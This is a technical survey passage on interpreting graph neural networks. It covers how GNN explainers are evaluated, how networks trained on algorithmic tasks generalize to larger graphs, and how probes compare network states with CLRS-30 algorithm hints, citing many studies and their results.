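The triangle example is realistic. Himmelhuber and colleagues trained a three-layer graph convolutional network (GCN) on BA-Shapes. A GCN is a common design that weights each neighbour's message according to how many edges the two nodes have. They then gave the network fragments of the graph. It classified left shoulder nodes correctly in nearly all cases, with similarly low uncertainty, whether it was given only the house, only the triangle or only the square. They argue that the smaller fragments are therefore better explanations.

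One proposed remedy is a motif search, in which the researcher tries several candidate subgraphs around the target node before testing any explainer, and uses the best one as the ground truth for that network. This ties the ground truth to a particular network, but the researcher has to think of the right candidate. The network also receives each subgraph without its surroundings, and its training data contained nothing like that.

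Longa and colleagues ran into both difficulties. In one of their datasets, the positive class has a 3 × 3 grid attached to a BA graph. The base graphs contain no squares, so a single square is enough to identify the class. An explainer that correctly marks one square therefore loses points for missing the rest of the grid.

Each graph in another dataset is a random graph with one, two, or either three or four star-shaped motifs attached, and the network has to tell these three classes apart. The networks that Longa and colleagues analysed reached about 99% accuracy. When given only the stars, every network predicted "three or four", even for a single star. The expected explanation was therefore not enough to produce the right answer for two of the three classes. The networks may still have used the stars, because they added up the vectors of all nodes before classifying the graph. Removing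 most of the nodes therefore changed the total, whether or not those nodes were evidence for the class.

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a shortcut in BA-2Motifs. A house has one more edge than a five-node cycle. Each graph has 25 nodes, and those with a house have 26 edges (average degree 2.08), while those with a cycle have 25 (average degree 2). A network can therefore classify every graph correctly from the average degree alone, without locating the motif.

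Fontanesi and colleagues trained three kinds of GNN on the dataset, and all reached 100% accuracy. Measured against the planted motif, the explainer Integrated Gradients scored 1.0 on a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours, but only 0.776 on a recursive network with untrained message-passing weights. When they instead counted the nodes with more than three edges as the correct explanation, since these raise the average degree, the score rose to 1.0 for the recursive network and fell to 0.412 for the GIN. The explainer may therefore have described the recursive network correctly, even though it did badly on the standard test against the planted motif.

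This argument is somewhat circular, because Fontanesi and colleagues infer what the networks use from the same explainers that the benchmark is supposed to grade. On two similar datasets, Integrated Gradients scored 1.0 against the high-degree nodes for the GIN as well. The researchers suspect that gradients simply favour such nodes when all input vectors are identical. For the recursive network, a second explainer that does not use gradients also matched the high-degree nodes perfectly, which supports their conclusion. A direct intervention would be more convincing. Adding one edge to the base of a cycle graph raises its average degree to 2.08, and a network that relies on the average should then switch its answer to "house".

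*GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) carried out an intervention of this kind. Its method generates graphs that a network assigns to a chosen class with high confidence. Wang and Shen applied it to a GCN with a test accuracy of 0.9964 on graphs with coloured nodes and four possible motifs. For a variant of the house called House-X, the generated graph did not match the motif, yet the network assigned it to the House-X class with a probability of 1. Wang and Shen guessed that the network relied only on how many neighbours of other colours certain nodes had.

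To test the guess, Wang and Shen drew eight wrong motifs that satisfied this looser rule and attached each one to the same 5,000 base graphs. The network accepted the real House-X in 4,990 graphs and each wrong motif in between 2,749 and 4,403. The network clearly does not require an exact House-X, but the looser rule does not fully describe its behavior, since it still rejected many graphs with wrong motifs. This evidence is less open to the objection about isolated fragments because the wrong motifs were placed in whole graphs.

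### Scores based on deleting edges

Another option is to drop the motif and score an explanation by its effect on the network. These scores, known as fidelity scores, apply to parts of the input the same two checks that researchers use for circuits. Longa and colleagues define them with g, the probability that the network assigns to the predicted class:

$$F_{\text{suf}} = g(G) - g(G_{\text{exp}}), \qquad F_{\text{com}} = g(G) - g(G \setminus G_{\text{exp}})$$

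G is the whole graph and G_exp is the explanation. If the explanation is sufficient, the network gives nearly the same probability from the explanation alone, and F_suf is close to 0. If the explanation is necessary, removing it makes the probability drop sharply, and F_com is close to 1. Because explainers produce graded scores, Longa and colleagues average both measures over many cut-offs.

In the triangle example, necessity alone does not distinguish the three explanations. The triangle and the square share an edge, so deleting any of the three explanations destroys the triangle and changes the answer. Sufficiency rules out the square, because the network does not answer "house" when it is given only those four edges. The whole house and the triangle still score equally on both measures, so the score must also account for size to favor the triangle. The benchmark *BAGEL* (2022) makes the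 same point with the most extreme case, the full input, which is always a faithful explanation.

That example assumes that the network still detects triangles correctly in any fragment. A trained network may behave unpredictably on graphs with missing pieces, because they lie outside its training distribution. A drop in probability can then mean that the deleted edges mattered, or only that the remaining graph was unlike the training graphs.

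Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) documented in *GInX-Eval* how badly this can distort scores. They scored each explanation by whether it alone preserves the network's prediction. On all but one of the datasets with an annotated ground truth, the annotated explanation scored only about 0.5 out of 1. Randomly chosen edges got the highest score of any method on BA-2Motifs, and an explainer that deliberately reversed the annotation got the highest on a dataset of handwritten digits. As Amara and colleagues acknowledge, these results don't show whether the network uses something other than the annotated explanation or whether truncating the graphs disrupted its predictions.

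How the edge is removed also matters. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two interventions. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recalculates everything that depends on it, while message suppression leaves the edge in place and sets its message to zero. If a node averages the messages from three neighbours and a researcher removes two of the edges, the remaining message's weight rises to 1 under structural deletion but stays at one third under message suppression.

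They proved that the two interventions are equivalent if zero messages never affect the result and the weights don't depend on which edges are present. Networks that add up unweighted messages, such as GINs, meet both conditions, but GCNs and attention networks do not. Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of Integrated Gradients, one for each intervention, and tested each under both. In nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and network that they could analyse, each version scored better under its own intervention. Two groups comparing the same explainers on the same networks could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they used different interventions.

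Their result matters for the shortest-path networks in the earlier sections, which combine messages by taking the minimum. In the four-node graph, b's estimate at the second step is 3, through a. Deleting the edge a–b raises the estimate to 5, the correct value without that edge. Setting the message from a to zero instead makes the minimum 0, as if b were the source. Anyone who tests an explainer on such a network should delete the edge or replace its message with the stand-in for infinity.

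Work at the ICLR conference has raised doubts about fidelity both as a measurement and as a goal. According to Di Mauro and colleagues, Azzolin and colleagues showed in 2025 that the different faithfulness scores are not interchangeable, and in 2026 constructed explanations that score well without explaining the network. In the 2025 paper, Azzolin and colleagues also proved that if a network gives a different output for every input graph, perfectly faithful explanations are uninformative. This is because every edge in the graph affects the output at least slightly, so a perfectly faithful explanation has to include them all.

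### Retraining the network

Amara and colleagues proposed retraining to deal with the problem of unfamiliar graphs. Their procedure, GInX-Eval, removes the top-ranked fraction t of edges from every training and test graph, then fine-tunes the network on the reduced graphs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. The score is

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{test accuracy after removal and fine-tuning}$$

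If accuracy falls even after fine-tuning, the removed edges contained information that the network could not replace. By this measure, many popular explainers, including those based on gradients, did no better than random. GNNExplainer and most methods that use a trained generator did better.

The procedure takes a lot of computation, and Amara and colleagues recommend it only for occasional checks. A more serious problem is that fine-tuning changes the network under study. In the triangle example, if the faithful explainer's three edges were removed from every house graph, the fine-tuned network could learn to look for the five-node cycle that remains in the other class, and its accuracy would recover. The explainer would then get a low score even though it had correctly identified the only edges that the original network used. Amara and colleagues note a related effect with correlated edges,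 where accuracy may stay level until all of them are gone. GInX-Eval therefore measures whether the edges are informative for the task, not whether a particular network relies on them.

A more recent proposal has the same limitation. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses explanations to guide a network's training, then scores them by how well that network performs on unfamiliar graphs. A high score shows that the explanations point to features that generalize. An explainer that marks the features a network should use could even score higher than one that correctly reports a shortcut.

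### Whether the scores agree in practice

Supporters of the motif test can reply that these failures may be uncommon. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared motif scores with a deletion-based score that combines necessity and sufficiency. It did this on BA-Shapes, on a similar dataset of trees with planted cycles, and on a molecular dataset. The two scores had a strong positive correlation on all three. An explainer that does better on one score will probably do better on the other, so researchers can use the deletion-based score where no motif is available.

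Longa and colleagues found a less consistent pattern across 12 explainers and eight architectures. On the dataset with planted grids, the best combinations of network and explainer scored well on both plausibility and fidelity. In another dataset, graphs in the positive class contain both a grid and a house, while graphs in the other class contain only one of the two. The scores rose together for the positive class, but for the other class high plausibility went with low fidelity. They attribute this to networks that learn to recognize the positive class and treat the other as the default.

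Longa and colleagues found no clear correlation overall on BA-Shapes, which conflicts with the earlier result. This may be partly because they pooled several architectures and measured only sufficiency on node classification tasks. They also found no correlation on the infection test.

The correlation is also weaker support than it seems. Both kinds of score should agree when a network relies on the planted motif, so a strong correlation is expected across networks that do. It doesn't identify which networks use a shortcut, and those are the ones for which the motif score is misleading. Longa and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between the scores as a warning that the network may have learned something other than the expected concept. This is probably the best use of the two scores, although a confusing fragment can also make them disagree.

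### Better generators and hand-built networks

Some of the pitfalls come from badly designed datasets, and a better generator can remove them. As part of a benchmark called GraphXAI, Agarwal and colleagues developed ShapeGGen, which generates graphs of varying size and structure together with their ground-truth explanations. The eight explainers tested on GraphXAI's datasets failed when the correct explanation was a large subgraph, a weakness that tests with small motifs miss.

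A generator can ensure that the evidence is unique and hard to guess, but it cannot control what a network learns from it. Researchers do not always distinguish the planted evidence from what the network learned. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) generates motifs with ShapeGGen and uses matches with them to measure "ground-truth faithfulness". *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (September 2026) scores explainers partly by the share of their proposed edge changes that touch the planted motif.

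In *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025) remove the uncertainty by setting the network's weights by hand. Their GNN imitates label propagation, in which each node takes the majority label of its labelled neighbours. They call an edge important if it belongs to a minimal set of edges whose removal would change the prediction. For the two-layer network, they prove that this definition includes every edge that helps carry the winning label to the target node.

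Because the answer was known, Nerini and colleagues could identify specific mistakes. Several explainers gave a high score to an edge leading into a neighbour even when they gave a low score to the edge from that neighbour to the target. This is inconsistent, because a message that never reaches the target cannot affect it. Nerini and colleagues added a step that lowers the scores of such edges. On a large network of scientific citations, it raised the average precision-recall score of an explainer called Deconvolution from 65.7% to 96.2%.

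They also found that, on dense graphs, some explainers produced scores too close to zero to rank reliably. Multiplying the network's weights by a constant below 1 improved the explanations without changing any classifications. A motif test could have detected the low scores in both cases, but not shown whether the explainer or the network caused them.

The benchmark covers only one simple rule, and its definition of importance leaves out part of the computation. Suppose a node has three neighbours with label 1 and one with label 0, and a one-layer version of the network predicts 1. The network counts all four labels, but removing the edge to the 0 can only strengthen the prediction, so that edge is unimportant by this definition. An explainer that gives it as much weight as the others counts as wrong, even though the network used it in the same way.

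## Testing the network on larger graphs before looking inside

Before probing a network or searching it for circuits, a researcher can train it on small graphs and test it on larger ones, which takes much less work. Bellman-Ford works on graphs of any size, so a network that executes it exactly, with enough steps, never gives a wrong distance. A single wrong answer on a larger graph therefore shows that the network isn't correctly executing an exact algorithm that works at every size.

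High accuracy on graphs like those in training is weak evidence that a network will do well on larger ones. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) compared several architectures at finding nodes whose removal splits a graph. All reached 100% accuracy on graphs of the training size, but between 69% and 88% on larger graphs.

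A failure has at least three possible explanations. The network may have the right rule but too few steps, as a two-layer network would on the four-node graph, where Bellman-Ford needs three. Small numerical errors may also build up. If a network repeats one layer that makes every new distance 1% too large, it gives 3.06 at the end of a chain of three edges of weight 1, which rounds to the right answer. After 100 edges, it gives about 172 instead of 100. The network may instead use a shortcut, such as treating two nodes as connected because both have many neighbours.

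### Changing one property at a time

These explanations predict different failures, but a test that only makes the graphs larger can fail to distinguish them. Many studies use Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which each pair of nodes has an edge with the same probability p. The CLRS benchmark mostly sets p to 0.5, trains on 16 nodes and tests on 64. The average number of neighbours then rises from 7.5 to 31.5, while paths get shorter. A 16-node graph has on average about one pair of nodes more than two edges apart, while only about one in 50,000 of the 64-node graphs contains such a pair. The larger graphs therefore test how the network handles more neighbours per node, but hardly test how it handles long paths.

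Mahdavi and colleagues separated size from density by using regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours. One test doubled the number of nodes from 16 to 32 and kept four neighbours per node. Another kept 32 nodes and doubled the number of neighbours from four to eight. The table gives the percentage of correct nodes, followed by the percentage of graphs with every node correct. Prim's algorithm connects all nodes using the set of edges with the lowest total weight.

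| Algorithm | Twice the nodes | Twice the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | 99.6 / 87.5 | 99.4 / 83.0 |
| DFS | 81.8 / 3.7 | 98.9 / 81.6 |
| Prim | 95.3 / 53.2 | 85.7 / 4.5 |

The network trained on DFS had more trouble with size, and the one trained on Prim's algorithm had more trouble with density. The Bellman-Ford result also looks weaker when whole graphs are scored. If errors occur independently across nodes, 99.6% accuracy per node leaves about 87% of 32-node graphs fully correct, which is what the test found. At the same error rate, only one or two in a hundred 1,000-node graphs would be fully correct.

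Neither test required long paths, because with four neighbours per node, three steps can reach up to 52 other nodes. To vary the diameter alone, a researcher could place 32 nodes in a ring and join each to the two nearest nodes on either side. Every node still has four neighbours, but the diameter is 8, compared with about 4 for a random regular graph of that size.

The way the input encodes a graph can also change with its size. CLRS gives node i of an n-node graph the id (i − 1)/n, so ids are 1/16 apart in a 16-node graph and 1/64 apart in a 64-node graph. Mahdavi and colleagues took a network that ran DFS perfectly on 16-node graphs and gave it the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph, with their original ids. The network failed, although the graph was no larger than those in training. Training with randomly spaced ids raised its accuracy on full 64-node graphs only from 25% to 32%, so the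 encoding was just part of the problem.

### Transformers that could solve connectivity but did not

A network can also fail on graphs the same size as its training graphs. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path joins them. The input was the adjacency matrix A rather than an edge list. This matrix has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and, in this study, also along the diagonal. The training data were a billion random graphs with 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08.

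The transformers got nearly every new graph of the same kind completely right. Ye and colleagues then tried two other kinds of 20-node graph. One kind had two separate ten-node chains, and the other had two separate ten-node cliques (groups in which every node is a neighbour of every other). The transformers got almost none of these graphs completely right. Adding layers and searching extensively for better training settings did not help.

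A test on larger random graphs could easily have missed this failure. With 100 nodes and the same edge probability, about 97% of random graphs are connected, and a network that answers "connected" for every pair would get every pair right on those graphs.

### Why L layers reach a distance of 3^L

To find out whether the architecture was at fault, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified version called the disentangled transformer. It has no MLPs, and each attention layer appends its output to the existing vectors instead of adding to them, so earlier results remain intact. For a graph with n nodes, the computation starts from h₀ = [I, A], where I is the identity matrix, and each layer computes

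$$h_\ell = \left[\, h_{\ell-1},\ \tfrac{1}{n}\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(h_{\ell-1} W_\ell h_{\ell-1}^{\top}\right) h_{\ell-1} \right]$$

W_ℓ contains the layer's trained weights. At the end, the network adds up all the n × n blocks in h_L and outputs "connected" for every pair whose entry in the sum is positive.

The solution uses powers of A. The (i, j) entry of A^k is the number of k-step walks from node i to node j. A step may stay in place, because each node counts as its own neighbour, so the entry is positive exactly when the distance from i to j is at most k.

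Let every W_ℓ be the identity matrix. Nothing is negative, so the ReLU has no effect. With one layer, h₀h₀ᵀ = I + A², and multiplying this by h₀ gives

$$h_1 = \left[\, I,\ A,\ \tfrac{1}{n}(I + A^2),\ \tfrac{1}{n}(A + A^3) \right]$$

The highest power is A³, so one layer detects connections up to distance 3. In a chain of four nodes, the two ends are three edges apart and their output is 1/4. In a chain of five nodes, the ends are four edges apart, their output is 0, and the network wrongly classifies them as "not connected".

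A second layer does the same to h₁. The block with A³ produces A³A³A³ = A⁹, so two layers reach distance 9. In general, each layer turns A^m into A^{3m}, and L layers reach distance 3^L. The reach triples because attention matches two nodes if both have already reached some common node, and such nodes can be up to 2m edges apart. One node then copies the other's information, which extends m edges further. A message-passing layer extends the reach by only one edge.

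Ye and colleagues also proved that no choice of non-negative weights does better. With sufficiently many nodes, the network always fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. (They define the diameter of a graph in several pieces as the largest distance within any piece.) If no layer ever links nodes from separate pieces, information spreads at most three times as far with each layer, so the network misses a pair at distance 3^L + 1. If some layer does make a false link, a small group of nodes is enough to cause it. For one layer, four nodes suffice, so in a graph of nine nodes, the other five can form a chain of diameter 4 and the false link remains.

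Experiments agreed with the theory. Trained disentangled transformers were at least 99% accurate only for pairs of nodes within distance 9 with two layers and 27 with three, even though their weights were not constrained to be non-negative. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9. It had MLPs, but its attention used ReLU rather than softmax, so the exact limit may not apply to language models.

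The ends of a ten-node chain are nine edges apart. Two layers were therefore enough for the chains that the original transformers got wrong, so the errors must have come from training.

### The algorithmic and the heuristic channel

Node labels carry no information about connectivity, so renaming the nodes should only rename them in the answer. For non-negative weights, Ye and colleagues proved that a layer has this symmetry exactly when every n × n block of W_ℓ has the form aI + bJ, where J is a matrix of ones. Trained networks came close to this form without any constraint. For the block that compares A with itself, the attention scores are

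$$A\,(aI + bJ)\,A^{\top} = aA^2 + b\,dd^{\top}$$

where d lists the number of neighbours of each node, counting the node itself. The term with a is the algorithmic channel, which builds up powers of A. The term with b is the heuristic channel, which multiplies the two nodes' neighbour counts whether or not a path joins them. For two nodes in separate cliques of ten, the algorithmic channel gives 0 and the heuristic channel gives 100b, so the network may wrongly report a connection.

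The training data determine which channel dominates. In the analysis, a score z becomes a predicted probability φ = 1 − e^(−αz), where α is a constant. Training lowers the score of each unconnected pair with strength α and raises the score of each connected pair with strength α(1 − φ)/φ. The upward strength is 99α at φ = 0.01 and about 0.01α at φ = 0.99.

Early in training, most connected pairs have low scores, so both channels grow. Once the algorithmic channel handles the pairs within its reach, those pairs contribute little to the gradient. The heuristic channel then mainly causes errors on unconnected pairs, and training shrinks it. But many connected pairs beyond distance 3^L in the data can keep it from shrinking, because the algorithmic channel gives them 0 and only the heuristic channel can raise their scores. If the heuristic channel raised all scores equally, the effect of one such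 pair at φ = 0.01 would balance that of 99 unconnected pairs.

Ye and colleagues proved that the heuristic channel disappears wherever training settles, as long as the push from unconnected pairs outweighs the push from connected pairs there. That condition is an assumption about the data and the trained network, so the result also needs experimental support. In one-layer networks trained on eight-node graphs, the heuristic channel first grew and then shrank. When the researchers kept only training graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the algorithmic channel accounted for nearly 100% of the weights' total squared size. When they allowed a diameter of 4, the networks relied more on the heuristic.

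Training on easier graphs didn't work either. Networks trained on graphs with a maximum diameter of 2 failed to generalize to distance 3, although one layer can reach that distance. The best training set included graphs with diameters exactly at the network's limit and none beyond it, though a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

The remedy also worked for standard transformers. Ye and colleagues retrained the two-layer version on random graphs with a diameter of at most 9. The retrained model generalized to the two chains and did better on the two cliques.

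The one-layer networks would be useful for testing interpretability tools, because a researcher can read the share of each channel directly from the weights.

### Earlier explanations for GNNs

Research on GNNs had already identified two reasons for failure outside the training range. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the output of an MLP with ReLU activations becomes almost exactly linear along any straight line away from the origin, soon after the input leaves the training range. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks and observed it at other widths and depths.

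This explains why the choice of aggregation matters for shortest paths. If a GNN sums its messages, its MLPs have to approximate the minimum. They can do this within the training range but not outside it, because the minimum is not linear. If the GNN instead takes the minimum of its messages, the MLPs only have to learn addition, which is linear.

A network needs varied training data to extrapolate even a linear rule. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, MLPs extrapolated linear functions badly when one input had been constant throughout training. A GNN trained only on edges of weight 1 has the same problem, because its training data contain no examples of how the answer should change with the weight. Edge weights therefore need a separate test, on graphs the same size as those used in training.

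The other explanation concerns the information each node receives. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) describes a node's surroundings by its d-pattern, all the information that d rounds of message passing can give the node. If all nodes start with the same vector, the 1-pattern is the node's number of neighbours, and the 2-pattern adds how many neighbours each of those has.

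Larger graphs can contain patterns that never occurred in training. Yehudai and colleagues proved that if every large graph contains such a pattern, some GNN solves the task perfectly on the small graphs but has an arbitrarily large error on the large ones. For example, a GNN can count edges by adding up the number of neighbours of every node and halving the total. Another GNN can do the same for nodes with up to 20 neighbours but use wrong values for the rest. If no node in the training graphs has more than 20 neighbours, both GNNs count the edges correctly throughout training.

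The theorem shows only that bad solutions exist, so Yehudai and colleagues tested whether training finds them. They labelled random graphs with the output of a fixed GNN, which guaranteed that a correct solution existed. They then trained another GNN on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes. With a constant edge probability of 0.3, the error grew with the size of the test graphs. It grew much less when they lowered the probability to keep the number of neighbours constant. On 100-node graphs, the error was smallest at a probability of 0.15, which gives about 15 neighbours per node, as in training.

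Mahdavi and colleagues object that this theory explains little about algorithms with many steps. After enough rounds, a node's surroundings include the whole graph, so every larger graph contains new patterns.

### Which algorithms extend to larger graphs

Recent results are more positive for some algorithms. The theorem by Nerem and colleagues covers Bellman-Ford, and Wittig and colleagues extended the theory to other algorithms, including a version of PageRank. PageRank scores each node by the scores of its neighbours, and it suits a GNN of fixed depth because more distant nodes have less effect on a node's score. With the usual damping factor of 0.85, the bound from Wittig and colleagues puts the error below 0.01 after 29 layers for a graph of any size.

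They also proved that ordinary message passing cannot approximate shortest-path distances unless the input marks the source. In their experiments, networks without the mark had test errors between 0.82 and 0.99, compared with 0.003 to 0.004 for networks with it. Marking a single node is not enough to approximate the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, which Prim's algorithm minimizes.

The networks with a marked source did equally well at every size. Their error was 0.0032 on graphs of 64 nodes and 0.0033 on graphs of 1,024 nodes. But Wittig and colleagues trained them on only two or three steps of Bellman-Ford, and the targets on larger graphs required no more steps than that. The result is good evidence that size alone does not disturb the learned rule, but it does not show whether the rule works on long paths.

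On other tasks, how well a network does on larger graphs depends on what else changes with size. In *GraphUniverse* (2025), networks trained on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes did only about 2% worse at identifying communities in graphs of up to 700 nodes. The GIN architecture predicted the number of triangles well at the training sizes but failed on larger graphs. Since message passing cannot detect triangles in general, the GIN may have estimated their number from a related property, such as density.

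*When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) examines neural networks that predict how the states of connected nodes change over time. The networks were trained on graphs of 64 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 8,192. Their errors generally grew with graph size when a few nodes had far more neighbours than the rest, and grew less when nodes had more similar numbers of neighbours.

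*Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that solution quality declined steadily as the graphs grew. The task is to divide the nodes into two groups with as much edge weight as possible between them. The gap in solution quality rose from 0.6% at 100 nodes to 4.1% at 200. The edge probability stayed at 0.1, so the average number of neighbours also doubled, and the experiment does not show which change caused the decline.

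### What different failures suggest

The table lists common failure patterns, the hypothesis each suggests, and a follow-up test that could support it. No pattern is conclusive on its own. For example, a sharp limit at distance 2 could come from a shallow network or from training graphs that had no paths longer than 2.

| Failure pattern | Hypothesis it favours | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are right up to a certain distance and wrong beyond it, at any number of nodes | The right rule with too few steps | Add layers, retrain with longer paths, and see whether the limit moves |
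| Errors grow gradually with the number of steps | Numerical drift | Round the intermediate values, if the task allows it |
| Accuracy falls when nodes have more neighbours, at constant size | A rule tied to the training density | Make the graphs larger but keep the number of neighbours constant |
| The network connects separate cliques | A shortcut based on neighbour counts | Compare separate pieces with many and few neighbours per node |
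| Errors appear only with unfamiliar edge weights | An MLP that imitates a non-linear step, or training weights with too little variety | Build the minimum into the network, or vary the training weights |
| A small graph fails when its node ids change | Dependence on the input encoding | Train with randomly spaced ids |
| The network fails even on the training graphs | Missing information or an unsuitable architecture | Mark the source, or use a more expressive network |

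### What success leaves open

Success on larger graphs is weaker evidence, because those graphs may also have the features that make a shortcut work. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this with bridges, which are edges whose removal disconnects part of a graph. Their best network scored above 98% on larger graphs, where nearly all bridges lay on chains branching off a well-connected part.

They then built 1,000 pairs of graphs, each with two dense communities. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joined the communities, which made it a bridge. The other graph had a second edge between them, so the original edge was no longer a bridge. The network classified the original edge correctly in both graphs for only seven pairs. Random guessing would have got both right for about 250.

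More varied tests can expose more shortcuts, but He and colleagues' reachability network passed a large test set while using a shortcut. Sometimes even perfect answers don't show which algorithm a network uses. Mahdavi and colleagues note that when the graph is a tree, each node has the same predecessor under BFS as under DFS, so trees of any size cannot distinguish the two. Only the intermediate values can distinguish Bellman-Ford from Dijkstra's algorithm.

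## Probing for the intermediate steps of a known algorithm

Comparing a network's intermediate values with those of a known algorithm requires a list of the algorithm's values. The CLRS benchmark, also called CLRS-30, provides these lists, which it calls hints, for its 30 algorithms.

### The CLRS-30 benchmark

CLRS-30 is named after Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Veličković and colleagues began with 94 algorithms and data structures from the book and kept 30, covering sorting, searching, dynamic programming, strings, geometry and graphs. The benchmark represents every problem as a graph. In a sorting problem, each number is a node, and the correct output is a pointer from each node to the next smaller number.

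The benchmark excludes tasks with numerical answers, because networks represent numbers in different ways and their scores would be hard to compare. For shortest paths, the network must instead output each node's predecessor. On the four-node graph, a should point to s, b to a, and c to b. The distances appear only as hints, and a separate bit shows which nodes the algorithm has not yet reached.

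The standard networks have three parts. Encoders turn the input and the current hints into vectors, a processor (usually a GNN) updates the vectors, and decoders turn them into predictions. One step looks like this:

$$h^{(t)} = P\left(E(x, \hat{y}^{(t-1)}),\ h^{(t-1)}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{(t)} = D_{\text{hint}}\left(h^{(t)}\right)$$

Here x is the input, ŷ stands for the predicted hints, and E, P and D_hint are the encoder, the processor and the hint decoder. After the last step, a separate output decoder produces the answer. The training loss adds up the errors in the answer and in all the hints:

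$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \sum_t \mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}^{(t)}$$

During training, the network receives the true hints instead of its own predictions about half the time. During testing, it always receives its own predictions, but the length of the reference trace still determines how many steps it runs.

### Turning a hint into a probe target

For Bellman-Ford, a natural target is a node's distance estimate at step t. The researcher freezes the trained network, runs it on many graphs, and fits a linear probe to the node vectors:

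$$\hat{d}_v^{(t)} = w^\top h_v^{(t)} + b$$

Researchers then score the probe on new graphs, for example by R², the share of variation in the true estimates that the probe explains. All nodes of a graph should be kept together in either the training data or the test data, because their vectors depend on one another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes the same precaution with language models by never testing a probe on a chain of reasoning used to train it.

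A high probe score can still be uninformative. Bellman-Ford produces 12 estimates in its three steps on the four-node graph, and nine of them already equal the final distance. A probe that read only final distances would get those nine right. Of the other three, b's 5 is the weight of an input edge, and c's infinity at step 1 follows from there being no edge between s and c. Only c's 8 at step 2 is evidence of an intermediate computation. The problem is worse on dense random graphs, where most estimates reach their final values within a few steps. Researchers should therefore report separately how well a probe does on estimates that later change.

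It also matters whether the network was trained on the hint. A hint decoder looks like a probe, but it is trained together with the network, and its errors change the network's weights. If it reads the 8 correctly, training on that target worked. If a probe finds the 8 in a network that saw only inputs and correct answers, the network developed the quantity without being told about it. This is better evidence that the network came upon something like Bellman-Ford by itself. (The CLRS code also uses the word "probe", but for a recorded feature of the algorithm rather than a trained model.)

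### Reading the answer before the algorithm has finished

A researcher can also apply the network's own output decoder earlier than usual. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) did this with the official CLRS baseline in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*. Insertion sort takes each number in a list in turn and moves it into place among those already sorted. The CLRS trace for 16 numbers has 15 steps, and after step 4 only the first five numbers are certain to be in order.

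Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the network on lists of 16 numbers and decoded its vectors after every step for 64 lists. The decoded list was already fully sorted in five cases at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. The reference runs all ended later, five at step 14 and 59 at step 15. That split is about what chance predicts, since a run ends one step early when the last number is the largest.

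The network therefore had the information for the complete answer long before insertion sort would have. It also predicted the hints badly. The output loss fell quickly in training, while the hint loss hardly changed, and the accuracy of a representative hint stayed low at all 15 steps. The published loss curves cover only 1,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 for the original CLRS baselines, so longer training might have improved the hint predictions.

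The architecture makes such a shortcut easy because, in the CLRS sorting tasks, every node exchanges messages with every other node. Each node could find the correct pointer in a single step by ignoring all numbers larger than its own and taking the maximum of the rest. The results do not show that the network does this. Mylonas and Spyropoulos note that an early solution does not reveal which procedure produced it, and that they used the decoder at steps it was not trained on.

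The advantage of early decoding over a probe is that it adds no newly trained component that could solve the task itself. The logit lens uses the same idea on language models, applying the model's final output matrix to the vectors of earlier layers. If this fails, the vectors may still contain the information in a form that the final matrix cannot decode. A variant called the tuned lens therefore trains a small correction for each layer, as *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) explains, but this brings back a trained component.

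An earlier experiment suggests that hints do affect the order of the computation somewhat. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, trained networks on insertion sort with and without hints and tested them on lists of 64 numbers. After each step, they counted how many of the network's pointers already matched its final output. Without hints, almost all of them matched within the first few steps, whereas with hints the pointers settled more gradually, in an order that partly followed the algorithm.

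That seems to conflict with the early solutions in the hint-trained network of Mylonas and Spyropoulos. But the two studies used different list lengths and measures, and probably different processors, so both results could be correct. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also concluded that a network may treat the hints as a separate task, which agrees with the 2023 experiment, where the pointers from the hint decoder were poorly related to those from the output decoder.

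### Trace predictions and attention in trained networks

Saldyt and Kambhampati, whose compiled networks were described earlier, also trained at least 128 graph attention networks for each of three algorithms. The table gives the networks' accuracy on graphs larger than the training graphs, when trained with and without the reference traces as extra targets.

| Algorithm | With traces, mean | With traces, best | Without traces, mean | Without traces, best |
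|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS | 94.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% | 92.2% | 90.1% | 91.8% |
| DFS | 11.8% | 21.0% | 16.5% | 20.6% |

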